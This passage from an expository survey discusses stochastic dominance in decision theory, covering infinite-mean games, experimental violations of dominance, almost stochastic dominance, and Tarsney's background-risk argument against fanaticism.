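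Their direct argument against Competitiveness uses a third career that pays less than poetry and is less fulfilling than law, and so is worse than both in every respect. Call it drudgery. They assume that people should not care which side of a coin brings law and which brings drudgery, or which side brings poetry and which brings drudgery, since these pairs are comparable. They also assume transitivity and the *sure-thing principle*, which lets a chooser ignore any state in which two options have the same result. Again there are three equally likely cards:

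| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | law | poetry | drudgery |
| Swap law and drudgery | drudgery | poetry | law |
| Swap poetry and drudgery | poetry | drudgery | law |
| Swap law and drudgery | poetry | law | drudgery |

Each swap makes no difference to the chooser, so by transitivity the last row is as good as the first. Both rows give drudgery on card 3, so we can ignore that card. The remaining cards give an even chance of law or poetry in both rows, but the two careers trade places, so it cannot matter which side of a coin brings law and which brings poetry. The left box is therefore as good as the right box without its dollar, so it is worse than the right box with the dollar.

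Someone who wants to permit the left box can reject one of the premises. One objection to rejecting transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money through a series of swaps. People with incomplete preferences already face this problem, but Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that it is more serious for people who violate transitivity. The sure-thing principle is more open to doubt, since Allais's choices violate it. The assumption about drudgery is hard to reject without giving up most reasoning about probabilities, so the argument for taking the dollar seems stronger.

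### When the mean is infinite

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The game pays 1 if this takes one toss, 2 if it takes two, 4 if it takes three, doubling with each further toss. If utility equals money, however large the amount, the mean is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + ... Every term is ½, so the total is infinite.

Dominance can rank some games that expected utility cannot. The Petrograd game pays 1 more than the St. Petersburg game after every sequence of tosses, so it dominates, even though both games have an infinite mean. The usual definition of dominance applies because every payment is a finite number. Problems like this are one reason *Exceeding Expectations* bases its theory of rational choice on dominance instead of expected utility.

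But dominance also has surprising consequences here, for example when a player can add a final coin toss that doubles the St. Petersburg payment on heads and cancels it on tails.

| Payment | St. Petersburg | Double or Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The rest of the two columns are also identical, so St. Petersburg strictly dominates Double or Nothing. Yet once the player knows the St. Petersburg payment, the final toss in Double or Nothing is a fair bet, whatever that payment is. St. Petersburg also dominates a version that doubles the payment on tails and cancels it on heads, even though the St. Petersburg payment is always the average of the payments from the two versions. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne, who credit a case of this kind to James Joyce, use it to argue against both stochastic dominance and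 the principle that equivalent prospects are equally good.

### An argument against equivalence

Lauwers and Vallentyne also rely on a theorem that Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published in 2009. Meacham gives a simplified version in *Difference Minimizing Theory*. Let g be the St. Petersburg payment. The gamble Double or One adds a coin toss and pays 2g on heads and 1 on tails, and One or Double does the reverse.

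| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg | g | g |
| Double or One | 2g | 1 |
| One or Double | 1 | 2g |
| Double or One − St. Petersburg | g | 1 − g |
| St. Petersburg − One or Double | g − 1 | −g |

The first three prospects are stochastically equivalent because each pays 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on. In the argument, this equivalence leads to a contradiction.

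1. If equivalent prospects are equally good, the chooser is indifferent between these three.
2. If a chooser is indifferent between two prospects, receiving one and paying out the other is as good as nothing. The prospects in the last two rows are therefore both as good as nothing.
3. They are then as good as each other, so receiving one and paying out the other is also as good as nothing.
4. But the first of them minus the second is 1 on heads and 1 on tails. This is a certain payment of 1, which is better than nothing.

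The argument works only because the mean is infinite. If these equivalent prospects had a finite mean, the combination in step 4 would have a mean of zero, so it could not be a certain payment of 1.

Meacham replies that step 3 confuses two kinds of indifference. A prospect that pays g on heads and 1 − g on tails combines enormous possible gains with enormous possible losses, and it has no definite mean. A chooser may have no preference between this prospect and getting nothing, but that does not make the two equally good.

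Suppose a second prospect pays g on heads and −g on tails. As with the original prospect, the chooser may have no preference between this one and nothing. Yet the original is better than the second, because it pays the same on heads and 1 more on tails. Having no preference is therefore not transitive. Similarly, someone may have no preference between poetry and law, whether or not law comes with an extra dollar, and still prefer law with the dollar to law without it.

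This reply is convincing, but it means that even prospects that pay only money can be incomparable when their means are undefined.

### Fair bets without end

Meacham accepts that a rational player must refuse Double or Nothing, even though the final toss would be fair after any particular St. Petersburg payment. He credits Easwaran with a point that makes this easier to accept. We can replace a certain payment of 1 with an even chance of 0 or 2, then replace the 2 with an even chance of 0 or 4, and so on. Every replacement is fair, and after k of them the prospect pays 2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ, so its mean is still 1. But if the replacements never end, the probability of being left with nothing is 1. A certain 1 is better than a certain 0, so an infinite series of fair replacements can make a prospect worse.

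Easwaran has also proposed a way to value some prospects whose means are undefined. We ignore all gains and losses larger than n, calculate what the remaining payments contribute to the mean, and take the limit as n grows. In the Pasadena game, the contributions to the mean are 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on, and their total depends on the order in which we add them. Easwaran's method gives about 0.69. It uses only the payments and their probabilities, so it gives equivalent prospects the same value. He requires the value to rise by exactly 1 if every payment rises by 1, so the method doesn't apply to some games. He is agnostic about whether it has a principled justification.

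Meacham applies a similar method to the differences between two prospects, after arranging the payments of each from lowest to highest. St. Petersburg then pays 1 more than Double or Nothing across the lower half of the probabilities, and the two pay the same across the upper half, so St. Petersburg's advantage is ½. Equivalent prospects always tie, and a dominating prospect always ranks higher. But the method does not rank every pair. It yields no value for the comparison between nothing and a coin toss that wins or loses the St. Petersburg payment, so Meacham's theory permits either option.

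## Do people choose as dominance requires?

When people can see that one option dominates another, they almost always choose it. But most people choose the dominated option when the same payments are listed in certain ways. Most of the experiments are evidence against the mean-variance score as an explanation for these choices, although the score also reverses some dominance rankings.

### The same lotteries listed in two ways

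Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, asked people to choose between two boxes of marbles. The colour of a marble drawn at random from the chosen box determined how many dollars they won or lost. One group of 88 people saw this version:

| | White (90%) | Red (6%) | Green (1%) | Blue (1%) | Yellow (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 0 | win 45 | win 30 | lose 15 | lose 15 |
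| Second box | 0 | win 45 | win 45 | lose 10 | lose 15 |

The second box is at least as good for every colour, and all 88 people chose it. Another group of 124 people saw a version that merged colours with equal payments:

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 90%: 0 | 6%: win 45 | 1%: win 30 | 3%: lose 15 |
| Second box | 90%: 0 | 7%: win 45 | 1%: lose 10 | 2%: lose 15 |

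Each payment has the same probability as before, but 58% of this group chose the first box, even though one participant in ten would play the chosen gamble for real. The CDFs show that the second box still dominates:

| Level x | First box: chance of x or less | Second box: chance of x or less |
|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| −10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 |

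The merged version hides this because a green marble wins 30 in the first box and loses 10 in the second. The first box also has two winning colours and one losing colour, while the second has one winning and two losing.

The second box has the higher mean (2.75 against 2.55) and the higher variance (about 140 against 131), so the first box has the higher mean-variance score if λ is above about 0.022. But the score depends only on the distribution, so the same box scores higher in both versions, and nobody in the first group chose the first box. With a λ that high, both boxes score below zero, so the chooser would rather not play.

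These choices are weak evidence against dominance as a norm. If most people had a considered preference for the first box, at least some of the first group should have chosen it too.

### Two choices made together

Tversky and Kahneman also asked 150 people to make two choices at once. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of 240 over a 25% chance of gaining 1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing 1,000 over a sure loss of 750. Both choices count, so what matters is the combination:

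| Combination | With probability 25% | With probability 75% | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | win 240 | lose 760 | 73% |
| Risky gain and sure loss | win 250 | lose 750 | 3% |

The second combination is better by 10 in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combinations themselves, people always chose the better one.

Dislike of variance cannot explain this result. The two combinations have the same variance, so the score ranks them correctly at every λ. Even someone who scored each choice separately would take the sure loss, because it has the same mean as the risky loss and no variance. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the result to people's tendency to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

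People who learned what they had done were very surprised, which suggests they had not meant to give up the 10. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a theory of rational choice must include dominance, but that such a theory cannot also describe how people choose.

### Splitting the outcomes

Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, used a method that produces violations more reliably. It starts with a lottery that pays 12 with probability 0.10 and 96 with probability 0.90. Changing the payment from 12 to 14 for half of the 0.10 probability makes a better lottery. Changing the payment from 96 to 90 for a small part of the 0.90 probability makes a worse one. They asked 100 undergraduates to choose between the better and the worse lottery in four such pairs, mixed in with more than a hundred other choices.

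| Better lottery | Worse lottery | Chose the worse |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (5%), 14 (5%), 96 (90%) | 12 (10%), 90 (5%), 96 (85%) | 73% |
| 3 (6%), 5 (6%), 97 (88%) | 3 (12%), 92 (4%), 97 (84%) | 61% |
| 6 (2%), 8 (3%), 99 (95%) | 6 (5%), 91 (3%), 99 (92%) | 73% |
| 4 (1%), 7 (1%), 95 (98%) | 4 (2%), 89 (2%), 95 (96%) | 73% |

In the first pair, the chance of 12 or less is 5% for the better lottery and 10% for the worse. The chance of 14 or less is 10% for both, and the chance of 90 or less is 10% for the better lottery and 15% for the worse. The better lottery's CDF is therefore never higher. Splitting the payments further makes this obvious:

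| | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | 12 | 14 | 96 | 96 |
| Worse lottery | 12 | 12 | 90 | 96 |

The overall violation rate was 70%, compared with about 50% expected from careless guessing. Forty-one people chose the worse lottery in all four pairs, whereas about six would have done so if everyone had guessed. On twelve other choices where dominance was easy to see, the violation rate was 4%.

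Birnbaum had predicted the result with a model in which an outcome gains weight when it is split into two entries. The worse lottery has two entries for high payments and one for a low payment, while the better lottery has one for a high payment and two for low payments. Cumulative prospect theory and other theories that build in dominance cannot produce this result.

Most people chose the dominated lottery, and the mean-variance rule cannot produce that choice either. In all four pairs, the dominant lottery has both the higher mean and the lower variance, so the mean-variance criterion and the score at every λ rank it higher, as dominance does. In the first pair, its mean is 87.7 against 87.3, and its variance is about 620 against 632.

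Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum, in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, found that violations persist even after people have practised splitting outcomes, so better instruction may not be enough to remove them.

The mean-variance score predicts a different kind of violation, such as refusing a free lottery ticket because the prize is too large. Dominance is easy to see in that case, and people seldom violate it when they see it. *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* describes the violations that mean-variance implies as "not commonly observed in the data".

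### Dividing money between two assets

Shavit and Rosenboim (2011), in *Using first degree stochastic dominance in allocation tasks*, looked for both rules in the same experiment. Participants divided an investment between two assets, one of which dominated the other. They did this for a pair with strong dominance and a pair with weaker dominance:

| | Dominant asset's return | Dominated asset's return | Advantage |
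|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 14% to 28% | 8% to 16% | 9 points |
| Weak | 12% to 24% | 10% to 20% | 3 points |

A control group got no information about the distributions of returns and so could not apply dominance.

Shavit and Rosenboim concluded that the participants who put everything into the dominant asset were using dominance and ignoring the mean-variance rule, and that the others did the reverse. The two groups also gave different ratings of how much variance mattered to them. Ten participants (27%) put everything into the dominant asset only when dominance was strong, while three (8.1%) did so only when it was weak.

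A mean-variance score can recommend spreading the money, since the dominated asset has a narrower range of returns and holding both can reduce the variance further. But spreading it does not necessarily violate dominance. Suppose the two returns are independent and every return in each range is equally likely. In the weak case, an even split has a 93% chance of returning at least 13%, compared with 92% for the dominant asset alone, so the dominant asset does not dominate the split. In the strong case, the dominant asset dominates every split.

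The ten participants who changed their behaviour could also have been using the mean-variance score in both cases. Under the same assumptions, with returns in percentage points, an investor with λ = 0.2 puts everything into the dominant asset in the strong case and spreads the money in the weak case. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people care about diversification than that they ignore dominance.

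### Do people want to obey dominance?

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people whether they wanted various rules to choose between lotteries for them. Dominance was the most popular rule, with 90% in favour. Only 9% wanted the opposite rule, which always picks the dominated lottery. The participants then made their own choices, including four between pairs built on Birnbaum's recipe. Of those who had wanted the dominance rule, 85% violated it at least once.

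The researchers then showed people each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and a choice they had made. People could change the choice, withdraw their support for the rule or leave the conflict alone. They faced 194 such conflicts over dominance:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Left the conflict alone | 49% |
| Changed their choices to fit dominance | 29% |
| Withdrew support for dominance | 21% |
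| Other changes | 1% |

People who resolved the conflict were modestly more likely to side with dominance than against it. For transitivity, they changed their choices in 66% of conflicts and withdrew support for the rule in only 5%. Conflicts that people left alone are hard to interpret, because they may have been tired, may not have followed the explanation, or may really have wanted to keep both the rule and the choice.

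Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this design favoured the rules, partly because the absurd opposites made them look good. They left the opposites out and used lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In one problem, a random number determines what both lotteries pay, in euros:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
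| Better lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Worse lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries pay 30 with probability 20%, but the worse one is more likely to pay nothing (42% against 38%). Someone who chooses the better lottery may still regret it if the number falls in the last column, where they get nothing and the other lottery pays 30. The better lottery has a slightly higher mean and a slightly lower variance, so the mean-variance rule gives no reason to choose the other.

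Of the 237 people who saw the payments matched in this way, 82.7% had endorsed dominance and 52.3% violated it in at least one of two problems. Another 112 people saw each lottery's payments listed separately, from lowest to highest, and none violated dominance.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person later corrected it and endorsed the rule, and intentional if the person kept violating the rule and did not endorse it. Of the dominance violations that fit one of these definitions, 45% were intentional. Among people who had endorsed dominance at the start, the figure was 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had endorsed the rule, which helps explain why violations looked more like mistakes in their experiment.

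The intentional violations are the most serious evidence against dominance as a norm, because the people who made them had a chance to reconsider. But if they wanted to avoid regret, their choices may not violate dominance once the regret counts as part of the outcome. Majority opinion can't settle what is rational, although it would be a problem for a supposed norm if most people rejected it after careful thought. In both experiments, however, most people endorsed dominance.

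### How well does dominance fit choices in general?

The problems so far were designed to produce violations, so their violation rates are a poor guide to everyday choices. Portfolio experiments give broader evidence. Suppose one of three equally likely states will occur, and a participant can buy three securities, each paying 1 in a different state. The securities cost 1, 2 and 3, and the participant buys 10, 20 and 30 units respectively, for a total of 140. Buying 30, 20 and 10 instead gives the same distribution of payments for 100. The 40 left over could buy more of every security, so the original portfolio is dominated.

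Someone who follows the mean-variance score would not make this mistake either. Spending the leftover money on equal numbers of the three securities raises the payment by the same amount in every state, so the mean rises and the variance stays the same.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the portfolios of 154 people who made many such choices. The participants knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was divided between the other two states. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1 on how closely their choices fitted a given theory. A score of 0.9 means that inconsistent choices wasted up to 10% of the person's budget.

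| Choices fit a utility function that | Share of people above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| respects dominance, whatever the unknown probabilities | 68.2% |
| respects dominance if all three states are equally likely | 44.8% |
| has the expected-utility form, with equally likely states | 28.6% |

Nobody's choices fitted dominance perfectly when the states were equally likely, but only 20 of the 154 people made choices that perfectly fitted any increasing utility function. Some of the misfit is therefore general inconsistency rather than a specific failure to respect dominance. The gap between the first two rows also reflects dislike of unknown probabilities, which differs from choosing a dominated option when the probabilities are known.

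In a similar experiment with known probabilities, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (*Ever Since Allais*, 2025) found that most people's departures from independence were small compared with their departures from dominance, a complete and transitive ranking, or both. If so, theories that drop independence but keep dominance fix the smaller problem.

A theory can also fit well because it rules out very little. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, measures how much conceivable behaviour a theory excludes, and her method can treat dominance itself as a theory. She applied the method to the certain payments that people find as good as various two-outcome lotteries. The general formulas of expected utility and cumulative prospect theory excluded few of the answers people could have given. They make sharp predictions only when researchers also specify which parameter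 values are plausible. Since both theories obey dominance, dominance alone cannot exclude more than they do.

Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, suggests how people might use dominance and still violate it. His model uses a mixture of twelve rules to predict choices between thousands of pairs of lotteries. Each rule simplifies the two lotteries and checks whether one simplified version dominates the other. The mixture closes about 97% of the gap in accuracy between a neural-network version of expected utility and the most accurate model in his comparison.

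One kind of rule compares lotteries only by their most likely payment. Suppose one lottery pays 10, 20 or 30 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and another pays 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first lottery dominates the second, but its most likely payment is 10 and the second's is 20, so someone who uses this rule chooses the second.

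## What can be done when dominance does not rank the options?

Dominance does not rank X, which pays 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, against S, which pays 5 for certain. The usual remedy is to assume more about the chooser's utility function than that it is increasing. A more recent remedy makes no further assumptions about the utility function but takes account of the chooser's other risks, which can make one option dominate the other.

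### Asking the chooser

People who know their own utility function can rank any two prospects by expected utility, as long as the expectations are finite. They can find the function by answering easier questions. For example, they can set the utility of 0 to 0 and the utility of 20 to 1, then ask themselves what chance of winning 20 would be as good as a certain 10, and what chance would be as good as a certain 5. If the answers are 0.65 and 0.4, those are the utilities of 10 and 5. X then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.5 = 0.695, and S has 0.4, so this person should take X.

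The method extends a few simple judgments to complicated gambles, but it doesn't test whether those judgments are sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that this is true even when the outcomes have a natural scale. Expected-utility theory allows someone who cares only about total welfare to use any increasing function of total welfare as their utility function. The method is also hard for a pension fund to apply, because the fund cannot question all its members and they would give different answers.

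### Assuming risk aversion

Let T pay 5 or 20 with equal probability, and let Y pay 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, as before. T is more likely to pay at least 5 and Y is more likely to pay at least 10, so neither first-order dominates. But every risk-averse person who prefers more to less finds T at least as good. T has second-order stochastic dominance over Y, because the area under its CDF up to any level x is never larger:

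∫ F_T(t) dt ≤ ∫ F_Y(t) dt for every x, with both integrals running from −∞ to x.

The area is the average amount by which the prospect's payment falls short of x, counting payments above x as a shortfall of zero. Pomatto and colleagues use this interpretation in one of their proofs.

| Level x | T: average shortfall from x | Y: average shortfall from x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
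| 10 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 10 |

Between these levels both shortfalls grow linearly, so T's cannot become the larger one. Above 20 the gap stays at 2.5, the difference between the means.

Someone who values every unit of money equally up to some level t, and has no use for more, values a prospect at t minus its average shortfall from t. The test therefore checks that all such people, whatever their t, find T at least as good. It also covers everyone else with an increasing concave utility function, because any such function is a weighted sum of these simple ones, or a limit of such sums. The test does not cover people like the traveller who needs exactly 10 for a ticket and would choose Y, because that traveller's utility jumps at 10 and so is not concave.

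Second-order dominance still doesn't rank X and S. The average shortfall below 5 is 1 for X and 0 for S, but the average shortfall below 10 is 2 for X and 5 for S. A prospect can never second-order dominate one with a higher minimum. For example, a payment of a million with probability 0.999999, and nothing otherwise, does not second-order dominate a certain 1, because someone who wants only 1 would prefer the certain payment.

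### Setting extreme preferences aside

Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed in 2002 to disregard people like that. Their *almost stochastic dominance* measures how badly a pair of prospects violates dominance. For the claim that X is better than S, the violation is the area between the CDFs where X's is higher, and the ratio is

ε = violating area / total area between the CDFs.

X's CDF is higher than S's by 0.2 from 0 to 5, an area of 1. S's CDF is higher by 0.8 from 5 to 10 and by 0.5 from 10 to 20, an area of 4 + 5 = 9. The ratio of the first area to the total, ε, is therefore 1/10. First-order dominance requires a ratio of 0. At a ratio of ½, the two areas are equal and so are the means. Leshno and Levy allow any tolerance below ½.

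X's disadvantage lowers expected utility by at most 1 times the steepest slope of the utility function, and its advantage raises it by at least 9 times the shallowest slope. X is therefore at least as good as S for anyone who never values an extra unit of money more than nine times as much at one level as at another. In general, the limit is 1/ε − 1. For the near-certain million against a certain 1, ε is about 10⁻¹², so only someone who values an extra unit about a trillion times as much at one level as at another could prefer the certain 1.

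Someone has to choose the tolerance, and the right choice depends on the stakes. Logarithmic utility has an infinite slope at zero, so it fails every such condition for a person who owns nothing else. For a person with 100 in the bank, the slope changes by a factor of only 1.2 between receiving 0 and 20, so a tolerance of 0.1 is far stricter than necessary.

### Adding a risk the chooser already bears

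Adding independent noise to two prospects never undoes dominance, but it can create it. Let Z be an independent *background risk*, such as uncertainty about a job or a house, that the chooser bears whichever option they take. For a concrete case, give Z a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle and a density that falls by the same proportion with every further step outwards. Its formula is e^(−|z|/ρ)/(2ρ). The *scale* ρ sets the width, and the standard deviation is about 1.41ρ. With a scale of 10, the tail probabilities are:

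| Level x | S + Z: chance of at least x | X + Z: chance of at least x |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.959 | 0.974 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.043 |

X + Z is more likely than S + Z to reach each of these levels, and every other level, so it dominates. S was attractive only because it guaranteed 5. Once the chooser's total also depends on Z, S no longer guarantees any minimum, and X gives the better chance of ending up with at least 5.

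Pomatto and colleagues prove that if X and Y have finite means and X's is higher, there is some independent Z for which X + Z strictly dominates Y + Z. Conversely, no such Z exists if X's mean is equal to or lower than Y's.

The proof starts from what noise does to the gap between two CDFs. If f is the density of Z, then at any level s

F_{Y+Z}(s) − F_{X+Z}(s) = ∫ [F_Y(t) − F_X(t)] f(s − t) dt.

The new gap is a weighted sum of the old gaps, with weights from the density of Z. The old gaps add up to the difference in means, which is positive. If the weights are nearly equal across the range where the CDFs differ, the weighted sum is also positive. The hard part is finding a distribution for Z whose density is flat enough around *every* level, including those far out in the tails.

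For X against S, the positive area is 9 and the negative area is 1, so the sum is positive if the density of Z never changes by a factor of 9 or more over a distance of 20. The same ratio appeared in almost stochastic dominance, where the weights were the slopes of a utility function. Christian Tarsney, who discovered the effect of background risk independently, shows in *Exceeding Expectations* that one option dominates another if the ratio of positive to negative area exceeds the largest factor by which the background density changes over the range of the payments. A Laplace density with scale ρ changes by a factor of at most e^(20/ρ) over a distance of 20, so any scale above about 9.1 passes this test. The test is sufficient but not necessary, and an exact calculation for this pair puts the minimum scale at about 3.3.

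### Why the tails matter

If Z is bounded, X + Z cannot dominate S + Z. For example, if the lowest possible value of Z is −1,000, then S + Z is certain to be at least −995, but X + Z could be lower. A bounded Z also cannot produce dominance when the prospect with the lower mean has the higher maximum.

Normally distributed background risk Z cannot make X + Z dominate S + Z either, even though it is unbounded. A very cautious person with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.4x) wants the average of e^(−0.4x) to be as small as possible. It is about 0.21 for X and 0.14 for S, so this person prefers S. Adding an independent Z multiplies both averages by the same number. If Z is normal, that number is finite, so the person still prefers S + Z. X + Z therefore cannot dominate, because dominance would require that nobody with an increasing utility function prefer S + Z. Pomatto and colleagues use the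 mirror image of this argument for the upper tail. They conclude that Z must have tails thick enough to make the average of e^(tZ) infinite for some t. Exponential tails are thick enough, and every ordinary moment of Z can still be finite.

Under Laplace background risk with a scale of 10, the cautious chooser's expected utility is minus infinity for both options, so this person cannot compare them by expected utility. Dominance counts only people whose expected utilities are well defined, so the theorem does not imply that the cautious chooser now prefers X.

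### How large must the background risk be?

Pomatto and colleagues build their Z from a wide normal distribution and, with a probability of about 1 or 2%, extra noise that thickens the tails. They calculate how wide it has to be for taking an even-odds gamble to dominate refusing it. The last column gives the Laplace risk that passes the density test for the same gamble.

| Gamble, in dollars | Standard deviation of their Z | Standard deviation of a large enough Laplace Z |
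|---|---|---|
| Win 12 or lose 10 | 3,525 | about 171 |
| Win 100 or lose 50 | 4,551 | about 306 |
| Win 100 or lose 70 | 11,102 | about 674 |

People who own a house or could lose a job commonly face uncertainty of a few thousand dollars. A single background risk Z with a standard deviation of 3,000 dollars is also enough for every pair of lotteries that pay between −10 and 10 dollars and have means at least 1 dollar apart.

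Someone whose background risk has this form cannot turn down the gamble on 12 or −10 without violating dominance, whatever their attitude to risk, even if they follow rank-dependent utility or cumulative prospect theory. Variance matters here only when two prospects have equal means. In that case, Pomatto and colleagues show that some Z makes the prospect with the lower variance second-order dominate the other.

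Although some Z is large enough to rank any given pair, no single Z is large enough to rank every pair. A person's actual background risk is fixed, so it leaves some pairs unranked.

The result also depends on parts of the distribution that nobody can observe. Suppose Z is exactly normal with a standard deviation of 3,500. Taking the gamble on 12 or −10 then improves the chance of reaching every level down to about 204,000 dollars below the average, which is 58 standard deviations. Refusing does better only below that level, and the probability of ending up there is less than one in 10⁷⁰⁰. Strictly speaking, then, the gamble does not dominate. But it would be odd if a person's duty to accept it depended on whether such remote tails were normal or slightly thicker. Allowing a tiny violation of dominance, as Leshno and Levy do, avoids this problem, but then not every increasing utility function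 ranks the gamble above refusing.

### Making dominance the whole theory

Most theorists treat dominance as one requirement among several, but *Exceeding Expectations* treats it as the only one. The August 2020 version relies on background risk to make that view plausible. Without background risk, the view permits a rescuer to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

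Background risk removes much of that freedom. Suppose the rescuer cares about the total amount of good in the world and is uncertain how much there is apart from this rescue. The 1,000-person plan has a positive area of 0.5 × 990 = 495 and a negative area of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A Laplace background with a scale of about 118 lives is enough to make this plan dominate, and uncertainty about the total good in the world is far greater than that.

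The theory needs four conditions.

1. The background is independent of which option the agent chooses and of how that option turns out.
2. The value of the final outcome is the sum of the background and what the option itself yields.
3. The background has "large tails", meaning that there is a limit to how fast its density falls in proportion to its height. Laplace distributions and anything heavier-tailed in common use satisfy this, while normal distributions do not.
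4. The background is widely spread compared with the stakes of the choice.

When all four hold, dominance comes close to ranking options by their means. Tarsney illustrates this with an act that causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two people with probability p. Acting has the higher mean if p is above 0.25. With a Laplace background that puts 95% of the probability within 500 lives of the centre, acting dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523.

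Tarsney uses the story of Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, to defend a claim that may seem absurd: that uncertainty about distant galaxies should affect whether someone ought to attempt a rescue here. Methuselah must choose between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Either choice seems reasonable. But suppose a box will afterwards give him a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000. The certain option then no longer guarantees him at least 100 good years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching that total or any other he might care about.

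The story shows how background risk can matter to someone who cares about a total. *Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems* notes, however, that the argument concerns people who want to maximise the total good in the universe, and may not apply to people who care about the difference they personally make. A donor who wants to have saved somebody does not count the good that exists elsewhere as part of the outcome, so dominance still does not rank a safe charity against a risky one.

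### Long shots

The theory's main attraction is how it treats tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. If value has no upper limit, maximising expected value requires giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one, a consequence philosophers call *fanaticism*.

If the act above saved 2,000 people instead of two, it would have a higher mean than doing nothing for p above 0.00025. With the same background, however, it would dominate doing nothing only for p above about 0.0030, which is twelve times as high. Raising the number saved to two billion leaves the dominance threshold almost unchanged, because a benefit that occurs with probability p can raise the chance of reaching any given level by at most p, however large the benefit is. If the option's other effects lower the chance of reaching some level by more than p, the option cannot dominate.

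*Exceeding Expectations* gives a rule of thumb for choosing between saving s lives for certain and a long shot at saving an astronomical number. The long shot can dominate only if its probability is at least roughly s divided by the background's *interquartile range*, the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the background's probability. For s = 10 and an interquartile range of a billion lives, the threshold is about one in a hundred million. Below that threshold, the agent may choose either option.

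The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two better-known ways to avoid fanaticism. One is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. But any cut-off looks arbitrary, and the advice can change when we divide one unlikely outcome into several even less likely ones. The other is to put an upper limit on utility. But if the utility of saving lives has a limit, there is some number n such that saving n people with a given probability is better than saving any number of people with a probability 1% smaller in relative terms. Tarsney's threshold avoids both problems with cut-offs, because it comes from the agent's uncertainty and depends on the whole distribution, so redescribing the outcomes doesn't change it.

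However, the threshold gives less protection than it first appears. Tarsney thinks that the interquartile range of our uncertainty about total value is at least a billion lives and perhaps much more. With a range of a billion, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving a vast population dominates saving one person for certain, so the agent *must* take it. Any increase in background risk that brings the ranking of ordinary choices closer to a ranking by their means also lowers the threshold for long shots. Tarsney acknowledges the worry that his theory requires too many such gambles, and replies that we would then have discovered a much better argument for taking them. This reply is consistent, but it will not reassure anyone who adopted the theory to avoid those gambles.

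### Is the background realistic and independent?

Tarsney argues for large tails partly from the size of the universe, which has no known upper limit, and partly from our uncertainty about which distribution is right. If we give some probability to several distributions, the mixture has tails as heavy as the heaviest of them. The argument from uncertainty is strong, and it applies to money as well as to total welfare. But the universe may also be infinite, in which case total welfare may be infinite or undefined whatever anyone does. Tarsney assumes that there is some way to compare infinite worlds but leaves open what it is.

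The conditions are harder to meet for people with narrower concerns. An investor who can declare bankruptcy has a lowest possible level of wealth, and a bounded background cannot make a gamble dominate an option with a higher minimum. Tarsney replies that we should give zero probability only to what is impossible or already refuted by observation, so even one person's lifetime welfare has no certain limits. He concedes that this is controversial.

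The assumption that the gamble is independent of the background risk is a more serious problem. Suppose the gamble on 12 or −10 wins exactly when the background turns out above average and loses when it turns out below. Accepting the gamble then makes good totals better and bad totals worse, so it cannot dominate refusing, however large the background risk is. Such links are common in the choices that interest Tarsney. For example, whether insects can suffer affects both how much a pesticide ban would achieve and how much suffering the world contains with or without the ban.

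We can try to restore independence by counting the part of the background that is linked to the option among the option's payoffs, and treating only the rest as background. But the linked part may be enormous. The option's payoffs would then span an enormous range, and the remaining background would have to be much wider than that range. So the theory may rank far fewer real choices than the examples with a simple Laplace background suggest.

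### Are all the remaining options permissible?

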